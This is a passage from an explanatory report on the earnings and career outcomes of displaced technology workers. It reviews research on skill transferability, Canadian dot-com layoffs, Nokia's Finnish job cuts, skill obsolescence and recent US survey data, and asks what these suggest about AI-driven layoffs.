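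The formula also doesn't separately account for the destination occupations' exposure to AI, though it gives more weight to those that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow. If AI eliminated all the analyst jobs in the example, the developer's transferability would fall from 0.60 to 0.46. Similar occupations tend to share tasks, so an AI system that can do much of a developer's work can probably do much of the work in the jobs closest to hers. Financial analyst, web designer and statistician may be among the easier moves for a developer, and Manning and Aguirre's list of highly exposed occupations includes the first two and a group of mathematical scientists.

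Manning and Aguirre acknowledge a version of this problem, writing that if AI made whole skills redundant in many occupations at once, people with transferable skills might face different options from those they have today. They also warn that the index cannot predict who will lose a job, that occupational averages hide large differences between individuals, and that an influx of displaced workers could change the occupations they enter. About 15% of occupations had no skill ratings, so they estimated the ratings from similar occupations.

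The economist Dimitris Papanikolaou (2025), responding to an earlier draft in *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"*, argued that the index's weights should reflect evidence about what helps displaced workers. The published index still gives its four components equal weight, which Manning and Aguirre defend as simple and transparent. Papanikolaou also suggested a version that counts housing wealth, since a home is the main form of saving for many households. His main point was that AI exposure is different from displacement, because a tool that takes over some tasks can raise demand for the people who do the rest.

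Papanikolaou and his colleagues studied American workers from 1980 to 2010 and found that technologies which raised demand for an occupation still modestly reduced the earnings of people already in it, while new entrants earned more. The losses were especially large for older workers and for those who earned more than others in the same occupation and industry. Papanikolaou took this as a sign that the skills behind high earners' pay did not transfer easily. A developer's salary helps her build savings, which raise her occupation's score on the index, but part of that salary may pay for skills that would not transfer if she left.

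### What distance predicts about earnings

If these scores accurately measure how similar occupations are, people who move to a similar occupation after losing a job should take smaller pay cuts. Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston (2015) tested this with the Displaced Worker Surveys of 2004 to 2010. They found that workers lost less pay when their new occupation was more similar to their old one, although each further increase in similarity helped less than the one before.

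One way to measure the distance between two occupations is to calculate the share of the first occupation's knowledge, skills and abilities that a worker could use in the second. This share can depend on the direction of the move. In a simplified calculation with three areas of knowledge, a human-resources manager could use 86% of her knowledge as an industrial engineer, while the engineer could use only 47% of his as a human-resources manager. The 86% does not mean that the manager is ready to work as an engineer, because the measure leaves out how much she would have to learn.

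In later work on 6,827 displaced workers, Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston compared this skills measure with one based on how often people move between occupations. A rise of ten percentage points in transferability was associated with earnings losses about 3% smaller on the skills measure and 1% smaller on the moves measure. Both predicted pay, but the correlation between them was only about 0.15, so the choice of measure can change which occupations look close. Counting moves can also mislead. Food preparation and sales scored as the closest pair of occupation groups, probably because both have high turnover.

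In the same study, with similarity between occupations held constant, people who stayed in the same broad industry had losses 7 to 8 percentage points smaller than those who left it. The developer who moves from software to a hospital might therefore lose pay even though her skill distance is zero. The gap may not come from knowledge alone, since some industries pay more. The estimates also leave out displaced workers who had not found a new job, and better workers may have had more choice over where they went.

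A similar occupation helps a displaced worker little if nobody nearby is hiring for it. In *Skill Remoteness and Post-layoff Labor Market Outcomes*, Macaluso (2025) compared the skills in laid-off workers' last jobs with those in other jobs in the same local labour market. People whose old jobs were less similar to other local jobs earned persistently less afterwards and were more likely to change occupation or move away. In the working-paper version, Macaluso estimated that the earnings difference between workers above and below the median on this measure was more than $10,000 over four years. A developer in Seattle has more similar jobs nearby than one in a small town with a single software employer, but she may also have to compete with thousands of others laid off in the same month.

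Barany and Holzheu (2025) found in French and American data that specialised workers are more productive in a suitable job but less likely to find one. For example, a programmer who knows one old billing system thoroughly may be worth a great deal to the few firms that run it, but have few other places to apply if the job ends.

### Moves to more and less demanding work

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot distinguish a promotion from a step down. *Skill Mismatch and the Costs of Job Displacement* (Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold, 2023) replaces it with two numbers, one for the skills a worker would have to acquire and one for the skills she would no longer use. In the invented example, the cosine similarity between developer and insurance data analyst is 0.82 whichever way the worker moves. A developer who becomes an analyst has to gain seven points of insurance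 knowledge and leaves three points of programming unused, while an analyst who becomes a developer has to gain three points of programming and leaves seven points of insurance knowledge unused.

Neffke and colleagues converted different skills into years of schooling so that they could compare them. They began with a survey of 20,000 German employees in 263 occupations and reduced 46 questions about tasks and knowledge to five broad skills. They then estimated how many more years of education and training people had in occupations that needed more of each skill. They used this scale to sort moves between occupations into four types.

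| Type of move | Skills to acquire (years of schooling) | Old skills no longer in use (years) | Earnings drop in the first year after displacement | Most common example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upskilling | 1.9 | 0.2 | 33.1% | Salesperson to office clerk |
| Reskilling | 1.6 | 1.5 | 33.5% | Office clerk to social worker |
| Lateral | 0.4 | 0.3 | 45.2% | Typist to office clerk |
| Downskilling | 0.2 | 1.7 | 45.4% | Office clerk to salesperson |

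The earnings figures come from German social-security records for 1975 to 2010. Neffke and colleagues followed 12,160 people whose workplaces had closed and matched each one with a similar worker who had not lost a job that way. A quarter of the displaced workers changed occupation immediately, compared with fewer than 3% of the matched workers.

Over the next 15 years, displaced workers who stayed in their occupation lost an average of 8.7% of their earlier annual earnings, while those who changed occupation lost 16.5%. Among those who changed, people who moved to more demanding work lost 8.9%, and within about seven years they were earning as much as they would have without the closure. People who moved to less demanding work lost 22.4% and had not caught up after 15 years.

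Total distance was a poor guide to these losses. Workers who made a reskilling move had to cross a gap of about three years of schooling, against less than one for a lateral move, yet they fared no worse. Pay depended more on whether the new job used the skills they already had. This weakens the pessimistic assumption that moving to the most unfamiliar occupation must bring the largest loss. But even short, lateral moves led to much larger losses than staying in the same occupation.

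Part of the difference could arise because different kinds of people made each kind of move. An ambitious worker might both seek out a demanding job and earn more in any job. When the researchers reweighted the groups to look alike before the closures, most of the gap remained, but records of past pay and education don't include everything about a person. Some of those who moved up also went back to school, and the share with a university-level degree rose from 6.2% to 9% in the three years after displacement.

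The displaced German workers in these records differ from today's technology workers in ways that affect the comparison. Only 6.8% had a university degree, and most had vocational training. A salesperson can move into many occupations that are more demanding than sales, but an experienced developer has fewer such options. If she takes a technical support job because it is close to what she knows, she may have little to learn, but she will leave much of her programming skill unused. The Germans with the largest long-term losses also left much of their old skill unused.

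## Administrative records of earlier technology layoffs

Economists have also studied technology layoffs directly, using tax and employer records from the dot-com crash of 2001 and the decline of Nokia's phone business about ten years later. These records track large numbers of people for years and do not rely on their memory of past salaries.

### How researchers estimate a displacement loss

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) developed the method that later studies adapt. The paper linked administrative records to build earnings histories for a 5% sample of workers in Pennsylvania, then examined people with long service who had left struggling firms in the early and mid-1980s. Most payroll records don't show why a job ended, so researchers have to infer the reason. If a firm loses 30% or more of its staff within a year, they usually treat the people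 who left as displaced, although some will have resigned.

A worker's pay cut understates what she lost, because she would probably have had pay rises if she had kept her job. Suppose a developer earned $100,000 before a layoff and $95,000 two years after it, while similar developers who kept their jobs went from $100,000 to $110,000. Her pay fell by $5,000, but her displacement loss is $15,000:

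Displacement loss = change in stayers' pay − change in displaced workers' pay = $10,000 − (−$5,000) = $15,000

The calculation assumes that the laid-off developer's pay would have risen as fast as the comparison group's. If the company picked its weaker developers for the layoff, their pay might have lagged anyway, and the estimated loss is too high. The choice of comparison group matters most in studies of young workers, whose pay normally rises fast. Jacobson and colleagues found that losses begin before people leave, so using pay from the final year as the starting figure makes the estimated loss too low, and researchers need a figure from an earlier year. Tax records also tend to lack hours worked, so a fall in yearly earnings can mean a lower wage, a shorter week or several months without work.

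In Pennsylvania, long-term earnings losses averaged 25% a year. The losses depended more on the local job market and the worker's former industry than on age or sex, which made little difference. Jacobson and colleagues reported in a 1992 working paper that even people who found jobs in similar firms had substantial losses. They attributed most of the loss to "some unidentified attribute of the employment relationship", which could be knowledge of one firm, a good match between the worker and the job, or an employer that paid well.

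This makes it harder to tell how much pay workers lose by changing field. If a laid-off developer loses a quarter of her pay after moving from a software company to an insurer, she might have lost much of it even if she had moved to another software company. To isolate the effect of changing field, researchers have to compare displaced workers who changed field with those who did not, as Neffke and colleagues did for occupations. Studies of technology layoffs mostly measure the loss from changing field together with the loss from being laid off.

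### Canada after the dot-com crash

Frenette (2007), in *Life After the High-tech Downturn*, applied a version of this method to Canadians who lost their jobs in 2001. He used a 10% sample of Canadian employees and studied those aged 25 to 49. Canadian employers have to file a form giving the reason when an employee's pay stops, so he could identify people whose employer had run short of work. He counted a layoff as permanent if the person did not return to the same employer that year or the next.

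Frenette defined high-tech workers as employees of computer and telecommunications firms, whatever their occupation. The figures therefore include factory staff and accountants as well as programmers, but omit programmers at banks.

Among employees of Canadian high-tech manufacturers, the share who permanently lost their main job rose from 1.9% in 2000 to 7.7% in 2001, during the crash. In Ottawa–Gatineau, where technology firms employed a larger share of workers than in any other Canadian city, it rose from 1.5% to 16%. In high-tech services, which include software publishers, computer systems design and telecommunications, the national rate rose from 2.2% to 4.2%.

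People who lost jobs in high-tech manufacturing in 2001 earned an average of $11,700 less in 2003 than in 2000, in inflation-adjusted Canadian dollars. Colleagues who kept their jobs earned $12,900 more over the same period, so the displacement loss was $24,600. Frenette also estimated a regression that controls for earlier pay, age, sex, city and firm size, and its coefficients imply the losses in this table.

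| Industry of the lost job | Job lost in 1992 | Job lost in 1997 | Job lost in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech manufacturing | $9,500 | $6,800 | $25,400 |
| High-tech services | $3,700 | $4,200 | $8,400 |
| Other manufacturing | $6,900 | $1,800 | $4,700 |
| Other services | $2,400 | Gain of $600 | $1,600 |
| Construction | $4,000 | $400 | $4,200 |
| Farming, mining and other primary industries | $2,600 | $100 | $3,800 |

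High-tech services are a closer match for today's laid-off developers than high-tech manufacturing. The earnings loss in high-tech services in 2001 was a third of the loss in high-tech manufacturing, but more than five times the loss in other services. Part of this gap is because technology firms paid more, so the same percentage cut was a larger dollar loss. Average pay in the Canadian high-tech sector was $58,900 in 2000, so a loss of $8,400 was about 14% of average pay.

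The much larger loss in manufacturing may reflect how many people lost similar jobs at once. Pay in 2000 was also at the height of the boom and might have fallen somewhat even without a layoff. The rest of the Canadian economy was still growing, so other industries had vacancies, but these did not prevent the losses.

Frenette included only people who had some paid work in 2003, which understates the losses because it leaves out those who were still unemployed and had lost the most. But he also required the stayers to keep the same main job through 2003. That excludes anyone who survived the 2001 cuts but lost their job in 2002, so the comparison group is unusually fortunate and the losses look larger than they were.

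### Where the Canadian workers went

Frenette's figures suggest that about 72% of laid-off high-tech workers who found a new job (1,132 of 1,570) found it outside high-tech, somewhat less than the four out of five reported in the study's abstract. Of the 2,027 laid-off workers in his sample, 21.6%, or about 438, appear to have had a high-tech job in 2003, and another 1,132 had a job in a different industry. The remaining 457 or so had no paid job in the records, perhaps because they were unemployed, self-employed, studying or abroad. The abstract's figure is the share of all laid-off workers who were not back in high-tech, including those with no job.

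| Industry in 2003 | Share of those working outside high-tech |
|---|---|
| Business services | 28.4% |
| Manufacturing | 18.3% |
| Consumer services | 15.6% |
| Education, health and social assistance | 11.8% |
| Public administration | 9.2% |
| Distributive services | 8.6% |
| Construction | 4.2% |
| Other services | 3.5% |
| Primary industries | 0.5% |

Few of these workers moved into the fields that career advice usually recommends. About 7% of everyone laid off worked in education, health or social assistance afterward, and about 2% in construction. Business services were the most common destination, and many firms in that sector could have offered similar technical work.

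The data do not include occupations, so they cannot show how many people who moved to another sector kept doing technology work and how many changed occupation. A programmer who went to maintain a hospital's computers counts the same as one who became a hospital porter. Frenette also estimated earnings losses by the industry people had left, not the one they entered, so his figures cannot show whether those who left technology fared worse than those who returned to it.

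Almost a third of the laid-off workers in the five largest technology centres had moved away by 2003, including 39% of those in Ottawa–Gatineau. Most went to smaller communities. This fits Macaluso's finding that laid-off workers are more likely to move away when few local jobs resemble their old one.

### Nokia's former staff in Finland

At the end of 2007, Nokia sold half of the world's mobile phones and employed about 23,000 people in Finland. Apple's iPhone and Google's Android system then took its market, and by 2013 Nokia's Finnish workforce had fallen to around 5,000. About half of the workers it shed had been in assembly-line or other jobs that needed no degree, while the rest included some of the country's best engineers. Two research teams tracked these workers through Finnish registers and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

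| | Ali-Yrkkö, Kuosmanen and Pajarinen (2022), in *Structural change in the ICT sector* | Barrios-Fernández, Harju and colleagues (2024), in *The Aftermath of a Superstar Firm Collapse* |
|---|---|---|
| People studied | 21,330 who left Nokia for any reason from 2009 to 2014 | About 11,800 who left around seven rounds of layoffs from 2009 to 2012 |
| Comparison | Finland's general unemployment rate | Similar workers whom other Finnish firms displaced at the same time |
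| Time of measurement | 2017, three to eight years after leaving | Three years after the layoffs for unemployment, five for income |
| Main result | 77% had work, and their unemployment rate of 11% matched the national one | Former Nokia staff were 5 percentage points more likely to be unemployed, and their income fell 10% further |

Both results can be true, because most former Nokia staff could have found work eventually and still have done worse than other people who lost jobs at the same time.

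The two studies nearly agree when measured at the same point. The five-percentage-point rise in the risk of unemployment was a 34% increase, which implies a rate of about 15% for the comparison workers and 20% for those from Nokia. Ali-Yrkkö and colleagues found that 17% of their leavers were unemployed after three years. The 77% figure looks better mainly because it comes from 2017, when many had been looking for work for longer. Only 62% had work one year after leaving.

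The larger sample also includes people who never had to look for a job. Nokia transferred its Symbian developers, who wrote the software for its older smartphones, to the consultancy Accenture in 2011, and outsourced information-management staff to two Indian companies in 2013. Microsoft took on more than 4,000 Finnish employees when it bought Nokia's phone business in 2014. If all 4,000 still had work in 2017, the employment rate among the other leavers would have been about 72%. Excluding the people who went to Accenture and the Indian companies might lower the rate further.

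Neither team could separate resignations from dismissals. Nokia typically offered 6 to 18 months' salary to staff who agreed to leave before layoff talks ended, so resignations were often a response to the cuts.

### What former Nokia staff lost

Unusually, Barrios-Fernández and colleagues compared displaced workers with other displaced workers. They matched people on age, sex, education, field of study, length of service and place of residence, among other things. The 10% loss they estimated is therefore in addition to whatever the comparison workers lost, so the full loss from displacement was probably larger.

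Much of the extra loss may have occurred because Nokia staff had been unusually well paid. Before the layoffs, their average income was about €53,000 a year, compared with €49,000 for the comparison workers. Five years later, the two groups had similar incomes. Losing that 8% lead would account for most of the 10% gap. The researchers thought the lead probably existed because a large multinational paid more than local firms. If so, the workers' incomes fell because they lost a high-paying employer, and their knowledge may have been worth as much as before.

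The team also considered whether Nokia had taught people skills useful only in the technology industry, where thousands of others were offering the same skills. They repeated the analysis with comparison workers from similar occupations, and the gap remained. This makes a glut of technology skills a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out knowledge specific to Nokia, such as how to write software for its discontinued phones. The researchers argued that neither over-optimism nor generous severance pay explained the gap.

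Education made it easier to find work. Among leavers with a degree, 15% were unemployed after three years, compared with 25% of those without one. By 2017, 84% of people with a master's degree or doctorate had work, compared with 74% of the rest. A degree did less to protect incomes. Graduates from Nokia were not significantly more likely to be unemployed than comparable graduates from other firms, but their incomes fell further behind those of their counterparts than non-graduates' incomes did.

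One year after leaving Nokia, people who had worked there for 12 to 15 years were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have a job than those who had worked there for under three years, but by 2017 they were 5.5 points more likely to have one. This suggests that a long career at a single technology company did not make people unemployable. The figures cover only employment, so they don't test human-capital theory's prediction that long service at one firm leads to a larger pay cut.

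Of the leavers who worked for companies in 2017, about 60% were outside information and communication technology. About 15% were in other knowledge-intensive business services, 19% in other manufacturing and 21% in other services. Of all leavers in work, 14% had jobs in the public sector or elsewhere. If none of those jobs were in technology, about 65% of the re-employed had left the industry, slightly less than the Canadian share. As in Canada, the figures are based on the new employer's industry, so many of these people may still have been writing software.

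### The Bridge programme

Nokia closed a phone factory in Bochum, Germany, in 2008 and faced demonstrations and calls for a boycott. It set up a support programme called Bridge in early 2011 to handle later cuts better. Staff at the affected sites could choose help finding another job at Nokia, help finding one elsewhere, support for starting a business, training, or a plan of their own. About 5,000 people took part in Finland.

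Nokia reported that 60% of participants had found their next step by the time they left. That figure cannot show whether Bridge worked, because many of them would have found something without it. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues tested the programme by measuring the gap between Nokia's leavers and the comparison workers before and after Bridge began. The gap should have narrowed if the programme had helped people find jobs, but it did not narrow for either unemployment or income. The test covers everyone eligible and all five options together, so it could have missed a benefit from one option, such as training.

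Bridge probably led more people to start businesses. It gave founders between €10,000 and €25,000 each, for up to four founders per firm, and Nokia took no equity. Of the high-skilled workers who left Nokia, 9% became entrepreneurs, compared with 3% to 4% of similar workers from other firms. Even before Bridge, graduates from Nokia were 3.5 percentage points more likely than comparable workers to start a firm. The difference was 5.4 points afterwards, but the estimate of the increase is too imprecise to be certain.

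Most of the new firms stayed small. Within eight years, the new firms were about 10 percentage points more likely to have closed than firms founded by other displaced workers. The survivors had sales similar to those of other new firms and employed just over four people on average.

The gap in survival disappeared among firms in Nokia's own fields, such as electronics, telecommunications and programming. This is some of the most direct evidence in these records that domain knowledge matters, because the same kind of founder did relatively worse in unfamiliar industries. However, the evidence rests on only 362 firms, and founders chose their own industry, so those with the best ideas may have stayed in technology.

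### Skill obsolescence in France

Technical skills can also lose value while people keep their jobs. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) uses French payroll records to follow managers and professionals who began their careers between 1998 and 2001. The share who started at technology firms rose from 17% to 31% during the boom. Those who started there earned 5% more at first than similar people who started elsewhere, but 6% less by 2015. Over the first fifteen years of their careers, they earned about €18,000 less in present value, or 4%.

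The researchers tried to rule out other explanations before attributing the slower pay growth to outdated skills. If the boom had drawn in weak recruits, the lowest-paid should have fallen furthest behind, but pay growth was lower across the whole pay range. People who joined technology firms from 1994 to 1996, before the boom, also ended up about 6% behind.

Weak demand after the crash would also have hurt later recruits, but those who joined from 2003 to 2005 soon caught up with their peers in other industries. Layoffs explained very little of the boom recruits' relative decline, because almost all of it happened while people stayed in the same job. The boom recruits were also no less likely to be promoted.

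The loss was confined to people in science and engineering occupations. Hombert and Matray also point out in *Beware of tech bubbles* that business staff who had joined the same industry in the same years did not suffer it. The loss was larger at firms and in industries with a high share of technical staff. They concluded that the cause was skill obsolescence, meaning that knowledge loses value when the technology it concerns goes out of use. The latest version of their paper, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026), reaches the same conclusion and adds that investors' money had gone disproportionately to the firms whose workers later saw the largest falls in productivity.

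This is an argument by elimination, since payroll records don't measure what people knew. It is still fairly strong. Firms may have held back later raises for recruits they had overpaid during the boom, which would explain why the early advantage vanished but not why pay fell below that of other people. The records omit anyone who moved abroad, became self-employed or had no job, so the results apply to people who kept working for private employers.

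In *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, a working paper that led to a journal article in 2020, Deming and Noray (2018) offer an explanation that does not depend on a boom. They used job advertisements to show that the skills employers ask for in technical occupations change quickly, so older workers' skills go out of date. Graduates in applied subjects such as computing and engineering earn high pay early on, but their advantage shrinks as they age. Many leave technical occupations, and the most able are more likely to do so.

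Together these studies suggest that some of a displaced developer's skills would have lost their value even if she had stayed in programming, so she gives up less by leaving than it might seem. But an older developer, whose skills may be the most out of date, has fewer working years left to recover the cost of training. It is hard to judge her prospects from people who chose to leave technical work, because they could wait for a good offer.

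### American firms that hired after the crash

Displaced technology workers can move to other industries only if employers there want to hire them. *Thy Bust, My Boom*, by Bai, Li and Ma, uses US Census Bureau records to study those employers. It compares non-technology firms in commuting zones (areas within which people live and work) that had large technology layoffs between 2001 and 2004 with similar firms in zones that had none. A zone counted as having large layoffs if at least one technology firm with more than 50 staff cut its workforce by 30% or more in a year.

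Within three years, employment at the firms near the layoffs had grown 2.5% relative to the others. The growth was concentrated in firms with up to 50 employees and in firms less than three years old, where it reached 4%. Changes at larger firms were not statistically significant. Bai and colleagues' explanation is that small firms could not match technology salaries during the boom but could afford to hire the workers after the crash.

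Many of the new jobs must have gone to people other than displaced technology workers. The researchers calculate that growth of 2.5% amounts to about a million jobs, while the American information technology sector lost roughly 403,000 between March 2001 and April 2004. That loss is a net figure, so the number of people displaced was higher, but many of them retrained, retired or returned to technology.

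Only some of the growing firms became more productive.

| Firm size | Employment, three years | Capital spending, three years | Revenue, nine years | Revenue per worker, nine years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 staff | +2.1% | −15.0% | −3.6% | −9.9% |
| 11 to 50 staff | +3.4% | +18.1% | +20.5% | +15.9% |

The middle-sized firms spent more on equipment and software as they hired, while the smallest ones cut their spending. A firm with six employees may be able to hire a former network engineer but not afford the new network she would build. The gains also grew over time, as one would expect if new systems take several years to produce benefits.

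For part of the sample, the researchers could link individual workers to their old and new employers. Firms of both sizes did better when they hired people with above-average skills, whether skill was measured by a record of high pay across employers or by long experience in technology industries. This supports the optimists, because experience from technology firms seems to have been useful to retailers, builders and wholesalers. However, the comparison firms include those that hired no displaced technology workers, and a business that was already doing well could attract better people, both of which weaken this evidence.

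The estimates for middle-sized firms are also surprisingly large. For a company of 25 people, 3.4% growth in employment is less than one extra employee. That and some new equipment seem like small changes to explain a revenue increase of a fifth. Areas with large technology employers may have differed from the comparison areas in other ways, although Bai and colleagues matched firms on the local share of technology jobs and found no difference in employment trends before the layoffs.

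The workers who moved gained less than the best of their new employers. Between the year before the layoffs and the year after, earnings grew by 1.8% for people who moved to non-technology firms and by 5.3% for those who stayed at their technology firm. This gap of 3.5 percentage points is far smaller than the Canadian losses, but it excludes people who had not found a job within about a year and includes people who resigned to take a better offer.

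Most of the workers who changed sectors went into services, a category that ranges from law firms to hotels. Many of the others went into retail, manufacturing and finance. Finance firms near the layoffs grew no faster than those elsewhere, perhaps because banks had been recruiting technologists all along.

### Domain knowledge and automation

Researchers can rarely tell from these records whether a lack of domain knowledge held anyone back. The Canadian and American files don't list occupations, and none of the files describe what a person knew about the new employer's business. A developer who earned less at a hospital because she had to learn how wards work has the same tax record as one who earned less because the hospital paid less than a software firm. Researchers could come closer to an answer by linking occupation, destination and pay for the same displaced technology workers and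 comparing people who did the same job in old and new industries.

The earlier layoffs also had different causes from the layoffs that technology workers now fear. In 2001 investors stopped funding technology firms, and from 2009 Nokia lost its customers to rivals. In both cases programmers' work was as hard to automate as before, and employers in other industries still needed people to do it. AI agents can now do much of that work in any industry, so those employers may hire fewer displaced developers than they did after 2001. The records are a better guide to the layoffs of 2022 than to cuts that employers make because AI can do the work.

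## Where laid-off technology workers have gone since 2022

Tax records take years to reach researchers, so most figures on where technology workers went after the layoffs of 2022 come from LinkedIn and from firms that collect public online career profiles. These profiles show when someone adds a new employer but not why the old job ended, so the counts mix displaced workers with people who resigned for a better offer. Like the Canadian records, the counts also cover everyone who worked at a technology company, whatever their occupation.

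### Destinations in online profiles

In 2023 LinkedIn's research team studied Americans who had left jobs in technology and media. *Laid Off Tech Workers Flee To New Industries* (Catacora, 2023) reported that 37.3% had moved to smaller companies in the same sector and gave shares for four other destinations. The table's "other" row and right-hand column are calculated from those figures.

| Industry of the new employer | Share of leavers | Share of those who changed sector |
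|---|---|---|
| Technology and media | 37.3% | – |
| Professional services | 19.6% | 31.3% |
| Financial services | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| Manufacturing | 8.0% | 12.8% |
| Hospitals and health care | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Other industries | 23.1% | 36.8% |

The pattern resembles the one in Canada after 2001. Most laid-off workers left the technology sector. More of them went into services to other businesses than into any other sector, and few went into health care. As in Canada, some of those who joined professional services may be doing nearly the same work as before.

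Catacora calls all the leavers displaced, but LinkedIn could not have known that all of them were. The shares appear to cover only people who had found a new job. In Canada, about 23% of laid-off high-tech workers had no paid job in the records two years later. If the same percentage of LinkedIn's leavers had no job, about 29% of all the leavers would have been back in technology and media and 48% in other industries.

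Profile data are also likely to overstate how many people moved to professional jobs, because people who take other work may not update their profiles. A developer who takes temporary work in a warehouse may leave her last software job at the top of her page, perhaps because she hopes to return to it. The data will then either show her in a job she no longer has or leave her out. Someone who joins a bank as a senior engineer will probably add the job within weeks.

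People left technology companies in good years too, so a large share of leavers is not in itself a sign of trouble. *Tech Brother, Where Art Thou?* (2025), an analysis by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, found that before mid-2022, about half of the technology employees who changed jobs in a given month left the industry. By mid-2023, the share was more than 60%.

The share leaving technology could have risen without any more people leaving, although Revelio describes the rise as talent pouring into other industries. For example, if 100 people a month moved between technology companies and 100 moved to other industries, the share leaving would be 50%. If technology companies then cut their hiring so that only 65 people could move between them, the share would rise to 61%, even if other industries hired no more people than before.

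Education's share of people leaving technology companies rose the most, by more than a percentage point compared with the post-pandemic boom. Aerospace and defence, energy, and finance also gained share. The published figures do not show whether a university hired someone as a programmer, a lecturer or a fundraiser.

LinkedIn's and Revelio's figures do not separate sector moves from occupation moves, so they cannot show how often people crossed the larger barrier of domain knowledge. Profiles usually include job titles, so both firms could probably count how many developers were still developers after they changed industry. Andy Challenger, the outplacement executive, described mainly sector moves in *From coder to shuttle driver* (Nickelsburg, 2026). He said laid-off technology workers were increasingly turning to finance and health care, where they might be able to apply the skills they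 had.

### Pay, seniority and the employer's standing

Entry-level staff were more likely than others to leave the industry. Their share of moves out of technology was 5.6 percentage points higher than their share of all moves by technology employees, while the shares of mid-level and senior staff were 4.3 and 1.3 points lower. Revelio Labs suggested that experienced staff preferred to wait for the industry to recover. Human-capital theory would predict this, since they had more industry knowledge to lose by leaving. But technology companies may also have stopped hiring beginners, who then had to look elsewhere.

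People who changed jobs within technology earned an average of 18.6% more than before, while those who left technology earned 12% more. The difference could reflect industry knowledge that employers in the new sector did not pay for, or it could be that technology companies pay more for the same work.

Workers who left technology joined more prestigious employers, by Revelio's ranking, than those who stayed. Their new firms ranked 0.6 percentile points below those joined by people who changed jobs within technology during the boom of 2021 and 2022, while the new firms of those who stayed ranked 3.5 points below. A developer who could no longer get into Google might have had to choose between a start-up and a well-known bank.

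Pay rises this large are hard to reconcile with the losses that economists found after earlier layoffs. The main reason is probably that the average includes workers whom rivals recruited with higher offers but excludes those still searching for a job. Profiles also seldom list pay, so the salaries are probably estimates based on job titles and employers. The comparison omits people who kept their jobs, so it cannot measure how much pay workers lost by being displaced.

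These moves took place in a stronger job market than today's. In May 2026, Revelio's chief economist, Lisa Simon, told Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB (2026), that slower hiring had changed the technology workforce more than layoffs had, and that the hiring rate was still falling every month. A systems administrator in Seattle told Nickelsburg that he had applied for 180 jobs and had one interview in three months. He said he had interviews all the time when he was out of work in 2018.

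The new jobs may also be less secure. Megan Slabinski of the staffing firm Robert Half told Nickelsburg that companies were replacing permanent jobs with contract work, and that more people used to permanent jobs were considering it. A count of new employers does not distinguish contract jobs from permanent ones.

### Two changes of career

Nickelsburg, reporting for NPR, interviewed two people in the Seattle area who had moved much further from their old work. Brett Burden, a contractor who handled crisis communications for Microsoft, lost his job in the 2023 layoffs and is now training as a heating and air-conditioning technician. He enjoys the work, thinks it is safer from automation and earns more than he did in technology.

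Daniel DePaolo had been a software engineer for 20 years. He lost his job at Sports Illustrated, found another at a start-up within months and was laid off again half a year later. His next job burned him out, and he quit. After searching for about seven months, he started driving a shuttle bus for Microsoft employees. He told Nickelsburg he worried that if he tried to go back to coding, AI would make it obsolete.

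Burden's experience gives only limited support to the optimists, and DePaolo's only limited support to the pessimists. Burden worked in communications rather than in a computing occupation. He had no degree and described himself as low in the hierarchy, so he probably had less pay to give up than an experienced engineer. DePaolo was a technology worker who had been laid off twice, but he resigned from his last software job. Both men changed occupation, but neither tried to enter a profession that requires years of study before starting work.

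### The Displaced Worker Survey

The US government's Displaced Worker Survey avoids some of the problems with profiles. Every two years, interviewers ask a sample of households whether anyone lost a job in the previous three calendar years because the employer closed or moved, had too little work or abolished the position. The survey excludes most people who chose to leave, and it includes people who have not found work. The published results do not list computing occupations separately, which limits their use for this question.

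According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), 7.4 million people were displaced from their jobs from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 3.3 million were long-tenured, meaning they had been with their employer for at least three years. The table gives the January 2026 results for the three published groups closest to technology workers.

| Lost job | Long-tenured: working | Long-tenured: unemployed | All displaced: working | All displaced: unemployed |
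|---|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 66.1% | 18.3% | 67.6% | 19.3% |
| Professional and related occupations | 65.1% | 20.4% | 71.6% | 15.5% |
| Professional and business services industry | 60.3% | 27.1% | 66.9% | 25.8% |
| Information industry | 76.8% | 8.1% | 66.7% | 18.9% |

The rest of each group had stopped looking for work. Professional occupations include nursing, teaching, law and engineering as well as computing. The two industry rows include workers in every occupation.

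Prospects for displaced professionals seem to have worsened. In January 2024, 71.9% of long-tenured displaced professionals were working and 9.4% were unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 5. Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job* (2024). Two years later, the unemployed share had more than doubled to 20.4%. The share working had fallen to 65.1%, but the bureau does not count this as a clear change because a sample of this size could produce it by chance. The earlier survey covered job losses from 2021 to 2023, which included part of the hiring boom. This fits the view that figures from the first wave of layoffs make current prospects look better than they are.

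The two sets of figures imply that about 77% of displaced professionals who had been with their employer for under three years were working, compared with 65% of those who had been there longer. The gap could be because longer-serving staff have built up knowledge that only one employer values, but they are also older, and older displaced workers of all kinds are less likely to find jobs.

The pattern is reversed in the information industry, where about 55% of short-serving workers and 77% of long-serving workers were employed again. Even a difference this large may be due to chance in sampling. The survey covers about 60,000 of the roughly 130 million households in the United States, so each respondent represents more than 2,000 people. The 108,000 long-serving workers who lost jobs in this industry therefore correspond to about 50 respondents at most.

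About 49% of people who had lost a full-time job and found another were earning at least as much as in the old one, down from 62% in the previous survey. Among those from the information industry, the share was about 60%, but that is probably based on around 20 respondents. These figures only compare old and new pay, so they understate the losses from displacement.

The interviews record the occupation and industry of the lost job, and the monthly survey they belong to records those of the current job. Researchers could therefore use the individual responses to separate sector moves from occupation moves among computing workers, as they have for workers in general. They would probably need to pool several surveys to get a large enough sample. For example, if computing workers made up a fifth of displaced professionals, the 2026 survey would include only about 60 long-tenured displaced computing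 workers, about 20 of them without a job.

### Workers whom earlier technologies displaced

These data cannot show how people will fare ten years after the recent layoffs. In April 2026 Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels looked instead at Americans who had lost jobs to earlier technologies. Yahoo Finance's *Goldman Sachs' Blunt Warning To Laid-Off Tech Workers* (2026) presented their research note as a forecast for technology workers, but they had studied a different group.

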